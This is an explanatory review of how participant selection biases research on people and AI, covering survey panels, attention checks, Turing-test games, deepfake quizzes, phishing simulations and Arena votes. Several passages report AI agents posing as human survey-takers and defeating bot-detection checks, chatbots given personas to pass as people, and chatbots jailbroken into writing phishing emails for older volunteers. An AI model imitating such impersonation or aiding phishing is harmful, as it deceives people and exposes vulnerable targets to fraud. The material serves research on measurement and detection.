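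Paid workers can be attentive. *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (2020) asked people in a laboratory and online to choose between animated characters, and got reliable results from both groups. No participant failed more than one of the attention checks that used sound or video. In a similar earlier study, more than 75% of the MTurk workers failed most of these checks or ran out of time. The earlier study paid about $9 an hour and hid its checks by degrading the sound or picture, while the later one paid about $28 and gave explicit instructions. Both studies used MTurk, but because the pay and the checks both changed, it is unclear which mattered more.

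The most attentive panel may not be the most representative one. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* compared 13,053 people from nine sources with the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey. The samples that filled quotas for traits such as age matched the population more closely, even on attitudes that the quotas didn't cover. But their members were less attentive, largely because more of them answered on phones. A study of how carefully people read a chatbot's warnings would get different results from samples with and without quotas, and the quota samples, with their additional phone users, might give the more accurate result.

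*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. Panels that recruit and manage their own members did better on nearly every measure of quality than marketplaces that combine respondents from many suppliers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that Prolific, which manages its own panel, funded the study and employs two of its authors. The ranking is still plausible, because companies that manage their own panels can identify and remove members who give bad data.

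Panel members also differ from the public in how much experience they have with surveys. *Public opinion trends in American society* (2026) describes professional respondents, who take many surveys and may differ from people who take few. Members of probability panels tend to take fewer surveys than members of opt-in panels, which anyone can join. A professional respondent may have seen a well-known trick question so often that a correct answer shows only that they remember it. Similarly, someone who has taken part in several studies of AI-generated pictures will suspect a fake before being told there might be one.

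Common quality rules tilt samples further toward experienced workers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, admitted only people with an approval rate above 98%, and on MTurk they also required at least 100 approved tasks. Such a rule keeps out careless workers, but also everyone who is new. The survey company Verasight instead limits how many surveys each member can take.

### Attention checks and the people they remove

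An attention check is a question with only one acceptable answer, such as an instruction to select "disagree" in a particular row. People who skim usually miss it, and researchers then exclude them. The consent-form sentence on LabintheWild was an unusually hard check because few people read consent forms closely. Applying it strictly would have excluded more than 92% of the volunteers.

Failing an attention check doesn't prove that a participant's other answers are bad. Sulik, a psychologist quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026), points out that people can lose focus for a moment despite trying hard. Sulik expects 5% to 10% of data from a typical platform to be junk, so a check that half of the participants fail is probably measuring something else.

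Excluding participants who fail is also a further round of selection. On LabintheWild, younger visitors, men and bored visitors were more likely to fail. In the colour-vision experiment, people who passed got 57.4 of 84 items right on average, compared with 55.2 for those who failed, so excluding those who failed would have made the volunteers look slightly better at telling colours apart. In the other two experiments, it would have made no detectable difference.

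Excluding people who fail an attention check can bias the estimate of a treatment effect. Suppose that talking to a chatbot shifts the opinions of attentive people by 0.3 SD and those of inattentive people by 0.1 SD, and that the target population contains equal numbers of both. The true average effect is 0.2 SD. If 90% of attentive people and 40% of inattentive people pass the check, the average effect among those who pass is 0.24 SD.

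Whether researchers should want the higher figure depends on why participants weren't paying attention. Some ignore a text only because they are rushing through a badly paid survey, and would read it if they came across it at home. Excluding them makes the study more realistic. Others skim everything, including what chatbots tell them, and should stay in the sample.

The timing of the check matters too. If it comes after a long argument with a chatbot, more people will fail it from fatigue than in a control group that had an easy task. Excluding those who fail then undoes the random assignment, as uneven dropout does. A check before the treatment avoids this and can be simple. In the comparison of nine samples, two simple checks at the start considerably improved answer quality without making the samples less representative.

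### Bogus answers

Respondents who lie about who they are and click through the rest of a survey do more harm than those who skim. Pew Research Center calls them bogus respondents and says opt-in surveys attract them because people get more rewards for completing more surveys. In 2020, Pew analysed more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources and found that 4% to 7% of opt-in respondents gave untruthful or illogical answers, according to Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data*.

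A few per cent can badly distort the result when the question concerns something rare. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a December 2023 poll by The Economist and YouGov, which used an opt-in panel and suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. The figure made international news. Pew then asked its own panel, recruited by random sampling of home addresses, and found that the figure for young adults was about 3%.

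Bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers want more people from these groups and will let them into more surveys. Many also tend to agree with whatever a question asks, since a yes often qualifies people for further studies. Together, these habits can produce a large error in one group. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 60 are bogus and say yes to everything. Thirty of them claim to be under 30, an age group with 200 respondents, 170 of them real. If 3% of the real respondents in each age group hold some belief, the survey will show a rate of about 18% among those under 30 and less than 7% among the 800 older respondents.

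Surveys about AI often ask young people about rare behaviour, such as having a romantic relationship with a chatbot or asking one how to build a weapon. If 10% of an opt-in panel report such behaviour, most of those answers could be bogus. Pew found in 2023 that opt-in samples were about half as accurate as probability-based panels, and that their errors for young and Hispanic adults were on average nearly twice as large as those for the general population.

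Bogus respondents are hard to remove. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three screening methods. One method, matching respondents to official voter files, made the estimates worse because it removed valid respondents.

Litman, a co-founder of the panel company CloudResearch, led studies between 2018 and 2023 that suggest the nonsense on MTurk came from people, not from bots as many researchers had thought. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the team showed pictures to respondents with a record of bad data. When an object had different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant and brinjal, 96% of them gave the Indian name. The team then invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and found people abroad who spoke little English and took surveys for money.

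### Answers written by AI

AI makes this kind of fraud easier. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that uses a language model to take surveys. The program is given an invented age, education, income and home state, and it stores its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It moves the mouse, pauses as if reading, and types with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When it was told to type 17 if it was human and the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it always typed 17.

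That experiment shows what a program can do in a survey that its maker controls. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that on a real panel, a program would also need an account with a believable history, and would have to keep it while the company watches for odd patterns. They also want researchers to distinguish such programs from people who ask a chatbot to help with an answer. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is useful.

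In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested respondents on seven platforms for signs of AI agents. They first gave 12 tests to 211 people in person to see how often humans fail. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of these people failed them. The researchers kept the five that best separated people from AI agents, including an analysis of typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. The rate was 6% on Prolific, 20% on a Qualtrics panel and 41% on MTurk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically clear. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

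The Prolific-funded study of 10 platforms found far fewer agents, with 11% to 16% on MTurk and no more than 1% on any other platform. Its detector looks for automated software, whereas a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer can fail the tests Zhang and colleagues used. Such people probably account for much of the gap. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't released it. The study also included only respondents with high approval ratings.

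Use of AI by survey participants seems to be common, but estimates vary widely. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34% said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin gave a short survey about drones to about 50 people on each of Prolific and MTurk. They judged from keystrokes and pasting that fewer than 10% on Prolific had used AI, compared with more than 80% on MTurk. When they asked another 50 Prolific members not to use AI, they detected no use. They could not confirm these judgements, but such a request is easy to make.

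Zhang and colleagues had an expert who knew all their tests build a program to get past them, and none of the tests it faced detected it. The program took 22.5 minutes to finish a survey that took people about 8, and it cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. That cost protects researchers for now, but Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that AI agents have been getting cheaper quickly.

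At the end of their survey, Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 0.86 among people tested in person and 2.33 on MTurk. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. However, only about 59 people were left, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

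The permissive answers may have come from AI agents, in which case removing them was right. But some may have come from real people who use AI for surveys and see nothing wrong with it. Removing those people would make the sample look more sceptical of AI than it is. A filter for AI use is therefore risky in a study of attitudes to AI, because it can remove people based on what the researchers want to measure.

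Stricter identity checks have a similar drawback. CloudResearch requires members of one of its panels to show government identification and take a matching selfie. Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that the people most likely to refuse such checks include undocumented workers and political minorities, whom online recruitment was especially good at reaching.

### When results carry over

Experiments run on different kinds of samples mostly agree, even though the samples differ in many ways. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, examined 27 survey experiments that researchers had run on nationally representative samples and then repeated on MTurk with the same materials. Most of the original samples came from a panel that recruits at random by phone number or address and gives internet access to members who lack it.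 The experiments came from fields including political science, psychology and public health, and most tested whether information or framing changes people's attitudes. A later list of corrections gives the number of observations analysed as 69,599 and changes none of the conclusions.

Earlier work had shown that average effects were similar in the original studies and on MTurk. Coppock and colleagues compared effects within 16 groups, such as women, people over 60, conservatives and people without a college education. Of the 393 pairs of estimates, 59 differed significantly. Chance alone would produce about 20, so some of the differences are probably real. But no group showed significant effects in opposite directions in the original study and on MTurk. Of the 156 group effects that were significant in the original studies, 118 were also significant on MTurk.

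The results could be similar because the treatments affected nearly everyone equally, or because the effects varied a lot but in ways unrelated to who joins MTurk. The bias formula for experiments gives zero in both cases. To distinguish between them, Coppock and colleagues checked whether the groups that responded most strongly in an original experiment also did so on MTurk. Mostly they didn't, because the differences between groups were so small that their order was largely noise. The researchers concluded that these treatments have much the same effect on everyone.

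*Generalizing toward nonrespondents* also found broadly similar effects in survey experiments among eager and reluctant participants. This is evidence against the idea that eager participants respond differently to everything. However, the reluctant participants did eventually answer, so they may still differ from people who never do.

A researcher can therefore use a good paid panel to measure how much a short message about AI regulation changes people's support for it. The measured change is likely to be about right, even if the panel's level of support is far from the public's. It would be a mistake to dismiss such an experiment only because its participants are younger or better educated than the public.

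However, this evidence has limits that matter for AI. Coppock and colleagues could compare people only by age, gender, race, education, ideology and party. They argue that because these traits make so little difference, unmeasured traits are unlikely to make a large one. That is reasonable when participants read a paragraph about immigration, which nearly every adult has some basis for judging. It is less convincing when they talk with a chatbot, because some people have had thousands of such conversations and others none. Experience can change what people notice and how much they trust the answer, and it varies a lot among people of the same age and education.

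Suppose a label saying "written by AI" lowers trust in an article by 12 points among people who never use chatbots, and by 2 points among people who use them every day. If 40% of the public are daily users and the rest never use them, the label lowers the public's trust by 8 points on average. In a panel where 80% are daily users, it lowers trust by only 4 points. The panel would correctly show that the label reduces trust, but its estimate would be half the effect in the public. Weighting the panel by age would help only to the extent that age predicts chatbot use.

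MTurk in 2026 also differs from MTurk at the time of these experiments. If 41% of answers now come from AI agents or from people who paste in text, a new experiment there might find much smaller effects than the same experiment did before 2018. Coppock and colleagues also held the treatment and setting constant, so their results cover only differences between people.

Little published research directly compares AI use among panel members and the public. The in-person participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues were verified humans, but they weren't a random sample of the population. A team running a chatbot experiment can partly fill this gap by asking its participants how often they use AI, in the same words as a recent probability survey. It can then check whether the effect differs between heavy and light users and, if it does, weight the result to match the public's level of use.

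## Deception studies: detection games and simulated scams

Experience with chatbots should matter most when the task is to recognise one. Researchers study this skill mainly with games based on the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In these games, some of which keep score, a player called the judge exchanges text messages with an unseen partner for a few minutes and then guesses whether the partner is a person or an AI system.

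The main result is the fooling rate, the share of games with an AI partner in which the judge guesses "human". A high rate can mean the AI imitates people well, or only that judges guess "human" too readily. Bored judges who click "human" in 60% of games, whoever their partner is, will produce a fooling rate of 60% even for a terrible chatbot. Researchers therefore also report the human pass rate, the share of games with a human partner in which the judge guesses "human". For the bored judges, this would also be 60%. Equal rates mean that the judges can't tell people from machines or aren't trying.

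### A game with 1.5 million players

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game by AI21 Labs that more than 1.5 million people played in its first month. Each chat lasted two minutes, with 20 seconds to write each message. Anyone could play anonymously, as often as they liked, and the site showed players how many of their guesses had been correct. Players guessed correctly in 60% of games with bots, 73% of games with people and 68% of games overall, which implies that a little under four in ten partners were bots.

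Players made more than 10 million guesses, about seven each. The published rates are averages over games, so frequent players count for more. Because nobody had to register, the researchers couldn't weight the results by age or country. They describe their findings as biased towards English speakers with internet access and an interest in such games.

Many players also changed the test by pretending to be bots, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in messages from people. This didn't make them harder to recognise, since players who used such phrases still passed as human in about 75% of games. But it helped the actual bots, because when a bot wrote nonsense, players often thought it was a person imitating a bot. A customer on a company's help page would probably conclude from the same message that they were talking to a bot, so part of the 40% comes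 from players who were there for fun.

Suspicion shifts the rate in the opposite direction. Players knew that the game contained bots and spent their two minutes looking for signs of one, which few people do in an ordinary chat. Jannai and colleagues mention this as a limitation, but how far the two effects cancel can't be measured from the game.

### Unpaid players, paid workers and students

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists, have run Turing tests with several kinds of participants. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they opened a public website and recruited unpaid players through social media. The site had 45 AI partners, most of them versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 with different instructions about how to behave. The GPT-4 versions listed in the paper were judged human in 6% to 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for human partners. As a check on the judges,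 the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which was judged human in 22% of games.

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) then slightly edited the most successful instructions and repeated the test with 500 Prolific members, who were each paid to play one game.

In their third study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used Turing's original format, in which the judge chats with a person and an AI side by side and has to pick the person. The judge can't guess "human" every time, and pure guessing gives a fooling rate of 50%. The researchers ran the test first with psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, then with Prolific workers, and later repeated it on Prolific with 15-minute chats. The most successful AI systems had instructions to adopt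 the persona of a young person.

| Study | Participants | Chat | Fooling rate | Human pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues, 2023 | Over 1.5 million unpaid players | 2 minutes, one partner | 40% (all bots) | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2023 | 1,979 unpaid players | 5 minutes, one partner | 50% (GPT-4, best instructions) | 66% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | 500 paid Prolific members | 5 minutes, one partner | 54% (GPT-4) | 67% |
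| Jones and Bergen, 2026 | 126 students, for course credit | 5 minutes, two partners | 69% (GPT-4.5 with persona) | 31% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2026 | 158 paid Prolific members | 5 minutes, two partners | 76% (GPT-4.5 with persona) | 24% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2026 | 205 paid Prolific members | 15 minutes, two partners | 59% (GPT-5 with persona) | 41% |

In the last three rows, the judge must choose between the human and the AI, so the human pass rate is 100% minus the AI's. These human pass rates can't be compared with the 66% and 67% above them.

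GPT-4 and people got almost the same results with paid workers as with unpaid players, and ELIZA passed as human in 22% of games both times. The unpaid players could play repeatedly, but the pass rates in their first games were similar, at 51% for the best version of GPT-4 and 63% for people. Jones and Bergen had worried that unpaid players might not try hard, and that some of the human partners had pretended to be an AI for fun. If this pretending had lowered the human pass rate much, the rate should have been clearly higher among paid workers. However, the paid test had only about 100 games for each kind of partner, so it could easily have missed a difference of less than ten percentage points.

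The two tests gave similar results for GPT-4 but not for the older model GPT-3.5. In the open game, GPT-3.5 fooled judges in only 4 of 28 games when it had the instructions that worked best for GPT-4. In the paid test, with the edited instructions, it fooled workers in about half of 101 games. The paid test used a later version of GPT-3.5, which may explain the difference, but the edits or the new participants may also have contributed. The close match for GPT-4 could therefore be partly luck, with the effects of several changes cancelling out.

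The comparison between students and Prolific workers is cleaner, because both groups played against the same six AI systems, with the same screen and time limit. All six systems fooled Prolific workers more often than students. Across all games, Prolific workers mistook the AI for the human in 53% of cases and students in 39%. For Meta's LLaMa-3.1 with the persona, the rates were 65% and 45%.

A gap of this size can change whether a system passes the Turing test. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if judges are not significantly better than chance at picking out the person. Without the persona, both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 passed among Prolific workers but failed among students.

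The students weren't necessarily better judges in general, because each group also supplied its own human partners. Students compared the AI with fellow students, and workers compared it with fellow workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could ask about things they had in common, such as current slang or places to have lunch on campus. The persona is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, which was at least as large for GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 without it. It may still have contributed, since a young character may have competed better against the workers, who were 39 on average, than against the students, who were 21.

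Another experiment suggests an effect of similar size. Rathi, Bergen, Jones and a colleague had earlier found that people who only read the chats afterwards were 16 percentage points less accurate than the judges who had held them, but the readers and judges came from different populations. When Rathi, Bergen and Jones drew both groups from the same population in *Judging the Judges* (2025), the gap shrank to 4 points. The judges were about 64% accurate both times, so the gap shrank because the readers were more accurate. The readers also agreed with the judges in 68% of cases, up from 55%. Roughly 12 points of the original gap may therefore have come from who the readers were, though the two experiments also used different chats.

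For comparison, tripling the chat length lowered the fooling rate of LLaMa-3.1 with the persona from 65% to 56% among Prolific workers, a drop that could be due to chance. Changes in the AI systems can matter more than either. Between 2024 and 2026, the highest fooling rate in five-minute tests on Prolific rose from 54% to 76%, even though Jones and Bergen expected the three-person format to be harder for the AI. The participants came from the same panel, so better models and better instructions are the most likely reasons.

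Weighting participants by how much they said they used AI would not have closed the gap between students and workers. How often people used chatbots didn't predict their accuracy in any of the three studies by Jones and Bergen. Self-reported knowledge of language models predicted accuracy only in the open game, where the main difference was between people who knew nothing about them and everyone else. The students probably benefited from something they shared with their partners, which the usual background questions don't measure.

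Shared background was also the reason for a Finnish replication, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which tested the expectation that the Finnish language and culture would make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, so the model passed. But judges who are right 60% of the time would do this badly in about one in five tests of this size. The San Diego students were right in 61% of their games, so a test this small could easily miss an advantage like theirs.

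### Fake pictures, voices and videos

Quizzes about synthetic media work much the same way, except that players look at pictures or videos instead of chatting. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, put 120 difficult images on a website and showed visitors 20 at a time. The 165 visitors were right 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

The visitors were probably more interested in AI images than most people. In *Human vs. AI* (2024), which also compared people and software on generated images, participants who reported more experience viewing and making such images tended to be better at detecting them. This advantage hardly matters with Pavão's images, because even the visitors were close to guessing and the public could not do much worse. The choice of images matters more, because Pavão picked the AI-made pictures carefully. The 54% is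 therefore weak evidence of how well people would do with the average AI picture on social media, which may be much easier to spot.

Quizzes also tell people to look for fakes. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) showed people videos without warning them about deepfakes, which are videos that AI has altered or generated to show things that didn't happen. Participants judged 51% of the videos correctly. The paper compares this with the 66% accuracy of forewarned viewers in an experiment by Groh and colleagues.

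Forewarning probably explains some of these 15 points, but the two groups differed in other ways. They watched different videos, and many of Groh's participants had found the experiment's website on their own, so they may already have been more interested in deepfakes. Prior knowledge made a small difference even among the people who weren't warned. The correlation between guess and truth, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was 0.08 for those who already knew what a deepfake was and 0.02 for the rest. To isolate the effect of forewarning, researchers would have to warn a random half of the participants and show everyone the same videos.

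Other evidence suggests that people do poorly in ordinary conditions. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), a study of how crowd workers judge deepfake videos, cites research in which people without help performed close to chance when judging images, audio and video under conditions resembling those online.

Scores seem to rise further with repeat play. *Recent Advancements In The Field Of Deepfake Detection* (2023), a survey, describes a game in which people competed with software to spot fake audio. Accuracy was around 67% overall, and 80% among people who played more than 10 rounds. Practice may explain the difference, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

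However, the same numbers could arise even if nobody learned anything. Suppose 65% of players answer correctly 60% of the time, and the other 35% answer correctly 80% of the time. Together they average 67% in the first round. If the weaker players get discouraged and quit before the tenth round, those who remain will average 80%, although no individual has improved. Quitting early is common in such games. In the open Turing test by Jones and Bergen, 47% of participants played only once and 88% played fewer than four games.

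Researchers can separate learning from quitting by comparing each person's early and late rounds. Jones and Bergen allowed for differences between players and still found that accuracy rose with the number of games. But Pavão's visitors improved little over repeated attempts, and the readers studied by Rathi and colleagues judged 50 chats each without getting better. Those readers didn't find out whether they had been right until the end, so they had little to learn from. People outside a game usually lack feedback too, because nobody tells them which videos in their feed were fake.

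### From half fakes to one in a hundred

Many detection tests contain equal numbers of real and fake items. *Deepfake detection* (2020), for example, used 60 fake videos and 60 originals. An even mix is an efficient way to collect plenty of data on both kinds of mistake. But in most places where people might encounter a fake, the great majority of what they see is real, so the same skill has very different consequences there.

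In *Human or Not?*, players caught 60% of bots and mistook 27% of people for bots. Suppose people with the same accuracy judge 10,000 conversations.

| | Half are bots | 1% are bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 5,000 | 100 |
| Bots that judges catch | 3,000 | 60 |
| People whom judges wrongly accuse | 1,350 | 2,673 |
| Share of accusations that are right | 69% | 2% |
| Share of all guesses that are right | 67% | 73% |

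When half the partners are bots, an accusation is right more than two times out of three. When 1% are bots, about 98% of accusations hit a real person. In general, if p is the share of fakes, h the share of fakes that people catch and a the share of real items that they wrongly accuse, then

share of accusations that are right = hp / (hp + a(1 − p))

The usual accuracy score does not show this. It rises from 67% to 73% because there are now more real partners, who are easier to judge correctly. A participant who never accused anyone would score 99% on the same measure.

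People who rarely meet bots would demand stronger evidence rather than accuse a quarter of everyone they talk to, so they would miss more bots. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, treats each guess as a comparison between how suspicious something seems and a personal cut-off. If the players kept the same skill but raised their cut-off until they wrongly accused only 2% of people, the model predicts they would catch about 12% of bots. The fooling rate would rise from 40% to about 88% with no change in the AI or in the players' ability. In the 10,000 conversations where 1% are with bots, they would accuse about 12 bots and 198 people, so only about 6% of accusations would be right.

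Jones and Bergen make a similar point when they call their fooling rates a likely lower bound for settings where people aren't on the alert. This is reasonable for an AI system with the same instructions. Ordinary chatbots may fool people less often, because the researchers searched for the instructions that worked best, and most chatbots aren't told to pass as a person.

### Simulated scams

A simulated phishing test is closer to everyday deception than a detection game is. Phishing messages trick people into revealing information or opening a harmful link. In a simulation, researchers send similar messages with a harmless link and record who clicks. Participants aren't asked to spot fakes, and most of their email is genuine, so an unrealistic proportion of fakes is less of a problem. But researchers usually need consent, and asking for it alerts participants that something is coming.

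Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers. The volunteers were recruited through a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. They agreed to take part in "a behavioral study on emails", and each then received one to three messages. Twelve people (11%) clicked and were taken to a page that explained the study. With so few participants, the margin of error runs from about 6% to 18%.

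Carrier Management (2025), an insurance magazine that republished the Reuters report, also gives a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients send simulated phishing emails to their own employees. Of the millions of test emails sent in a year, 5.8% succeeded. This figure is not directly comparable with the 11% for older volunteers, because the 11% counts people, most of whom received more than one email, while the 5.8% counts emails. The older volunteers clicked on 12 of the 268 emails they received, or 4.5%, so by this measure they did about as well as the employees.

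Heiding and Lermen think their click rate is probably too low. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several messages within a few days, so they may have been more cautious than usual. Forewarning has the same effect in a deepfake quiz, but the effect is weaker here because nobody told the volunteers to look for scams. Consent could also make some volunteers more likely to click on an unfamiliar message, because they expect messages from the study and want to be cooperative, or because anything connected with a university seems safe.

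Recruitment through community groups probably lowers the rate further. Members of a computer club are likely to know more about online scams than other people their age. People who have early dementia or poor health, or who live alone and see few others, are less likely to join a club or respond to an invitation. They are plausibly the people in most danger from scams, but neither Heiding and Lermen nor Reuters reports how the volunteers compared with other older people. But club members also probably use email a lot, and people who don't open a scam email can't click on its link. If the target population is everyone over a certain age, including those who are rarely online, the sample could overstate the risk from email.

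The selection of emails pushed the click rate up. Reuters' reporters had the chatbots write several dozen messages and chose the nine that seemed most likely to work. Reuters acknowledges that this may partly explain the number of clicks, and adds that criminals might do the same. The 11% is therefore an estimate for good phishing emails sent to fairly alert and active older people. The same emails would probably get more clicks from older email users who had not agreed to take part in a study. For typical phishing emails, the 11% could be too high or too low, because the cautious sample lowered the rate and the hand-picked messages raised it.

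Clicking is also only the first step of a scam. The researchers took no money or bank details, so the study can't show how many of the twelve would have lost anything. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told Reuters that he had nearly lost $200 to a real scam the previous Christmas, which at least suggests the test found people who are at risk from real scams.

An earlier experiment shows how much the message matters. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested emails tailored to the recipient on 101 recruited participants. The click rate was 12% for control emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI produced without help, and 56% for AI emails that people could revise. Tailored messages are a different test, so the gap between this 54% and the older volunteers' 11% doesn't show that the volunteers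 were much more careful. Within this one study, changing the message changed the click rate by about 42 points, three times the gap between students and Prolific workers in the Turing test.

The comparison between AI and human experts is more trustworthy than any of the four click rates, because extra caution should have lowered the rates for both kinds of email. The experiment is small, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed, but it is good evidence that AI-written emails were roughly as effective as expert-written ones.

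Researchers could weaken the effect of consent by waiting several months to send the first email, so that participants stop expecting it. They could also record how many club members declined the invitation, and ask the club for the ages of those who did. Employers' tests avoid the problem of consent to each study and reach careless employees as well as careful ones, but they leave out retirees.

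## Public voting platforms: who votes on AI models, and what the votes show

Arena's ranking measures voters' preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, so it depends directly on who votes and what they ask. These votes have no known correct answer, unlike guesses in a detection game, where researchers know which partners were bots.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena can't simply rank AI models by how often they win, because some face stronger opponents than others. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry method, which statisticians developed for comparing things in pairs. The method gives each AI model a rating and assumes that only the gap between two ratings determines how often one beats the other. On the usual scale, if A's rating is d points above B's,

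share of votes for A = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings predict 50% of the votes for each side, and a lead of 400 points predicts ten wins for every loss.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. A 60–40 result implies a gap of 70 rating points, so A should be about 141 points above C and beat it 69% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. If voters then compare them and A wins only 60 of 100 votes, no set of ratings fits all three results exactly. The method picks the ratings that make the observed votes most likely, and under these ratings each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Here A has 120 wins, B has 100 and C has 80. The resulting ratings put A 47 points above B and B 47 points above C, which predicts that A wins 57% of votes against B and 63% against C.

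A single rating per model works well if voters broadly agree, but otherwise it depends on the mix of voters. For example, a model that gets 58% of the votes against another model on a site full of programmers, but would get only 43% from the whole population, leads by 56 rating points when it should trail by 49. Chance has a much smaller effect. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its current policy, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking, and with 1,000 votes against an equally strong opponent, the margin of error is about 22 points either way.

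Arena also shows new and leading models more often than others. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, the platform's founding paper, that the calculation corrects for this by giving more weight to votes on pairs that the site rarely shows. The correction works because Arena sets the probability of showing each pair. Nobody knows the probability that a given person will visit the site and vote, so Arena can't correct for who votes in the same way.

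### Who visits

In its first year, Arena did not pay users or require them to register, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes. About 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. Chiang and colleagues expected the users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. They offered more than 50 models for free to encourage people to take part, so some users probably came for the free access.

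The average user cast fewer than three votes, but a few cast far more. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined votes on certain pairs of models in a public record up to August 2024. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of those votes. Other Arena data don't identify voters, so *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) treats every vote as if it came from a different user. This makes margins of error too narrow if one person's votes tend to resemble each other.

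The audience is international. *Search Arena* (2025), which covers a version of the platform for models that search the web, counted 11,650 users in 136 countries, based on their IP addresses. Of these users, 18.7% were in the United States, 9.9% in Russia, 5.9% in Germany and 5.5% in China.

By June 2026, Angelopoulos was reporting more than 10 million visitors a month. An audience this large probably includes many people who are neither hobbyists nor researchers, so the founders' description may be out of date. But neither the announcement nor Arena's FAQ gives the voters' ages or occupations, which researchers would need to weight the votes to match a population.

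### What they ask

Visitors also choose the questions, which can affect the ranking as much as who the visitors are. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by topic and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development. They think software developers and AI practitioners are overrepresented. This is plausible, though the same person may ask for code on one site and recipes on another.

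Some visitors were only testing the models. At least 205 prompts asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", a well-known trick question for chatbots. More than 1,000 prompts were only greetings, such as "hi there". The answers to a greeting are often nearly the same, yet users picked a winner in 79% of these cases. Arena reveals the models' names only after a vote, so curious users have a reason to vote even if they have no preference.

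The questions voters ask affect the rankings because models have different strengths. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had an AI judge compare OpenAI's GPT-4 with Meta's Llama 2. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python (a lead of about 585 rating points), but only 53% on film recommendations (about 23 points). With so few prompts per topic, neither figure is precise, but the difference is much too large to be chance. On a site whose visitors mostly wanted film recommendations, the two models would have been rated nearly equal.

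Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people give more weight to the topics they care about and see how the ranking changes. This is a sensible way to correct for the mix of questions, but it can't show how a retired teacher would judge the answers to a travel question if nearly everyone who asked about travel was a young programmer.

### Which chats end in a vote

Voting on Arena is voluntary, so the data reflect "users' decisions both to use Arena and to vote", as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) puts it. By mid-2026, the site had collected more than 700 million conversations, eight or nine for every vote. Those conversations include a mode in which people talk to one model and can't vote, so the ratio doesn't show what share of users vote when asked.

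LMArena told users in 2025 that there was no pressure to vote if they were unsure which answer was better. This keeps out some arbitrary votes, but it can exaggerate the gap between two models. Suppose that in 1,000 chats, model A's answer is clearly better 240 times, model B's is clearly better 160 times, and neither is clearly better the other 600 times. If everyone votes and a tie counts as half a win for each model, A scores 54%. If only the people who see a clear difference vote, A scores 60%. A's rating lead grows from 28 to 70 points, though the models' order stays the same.

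The ranking of models can change if people's decision to vote depends on which model did badly. For example, if people tend to leave without voting when a model refuses their request, models that refuse often will rank too high.

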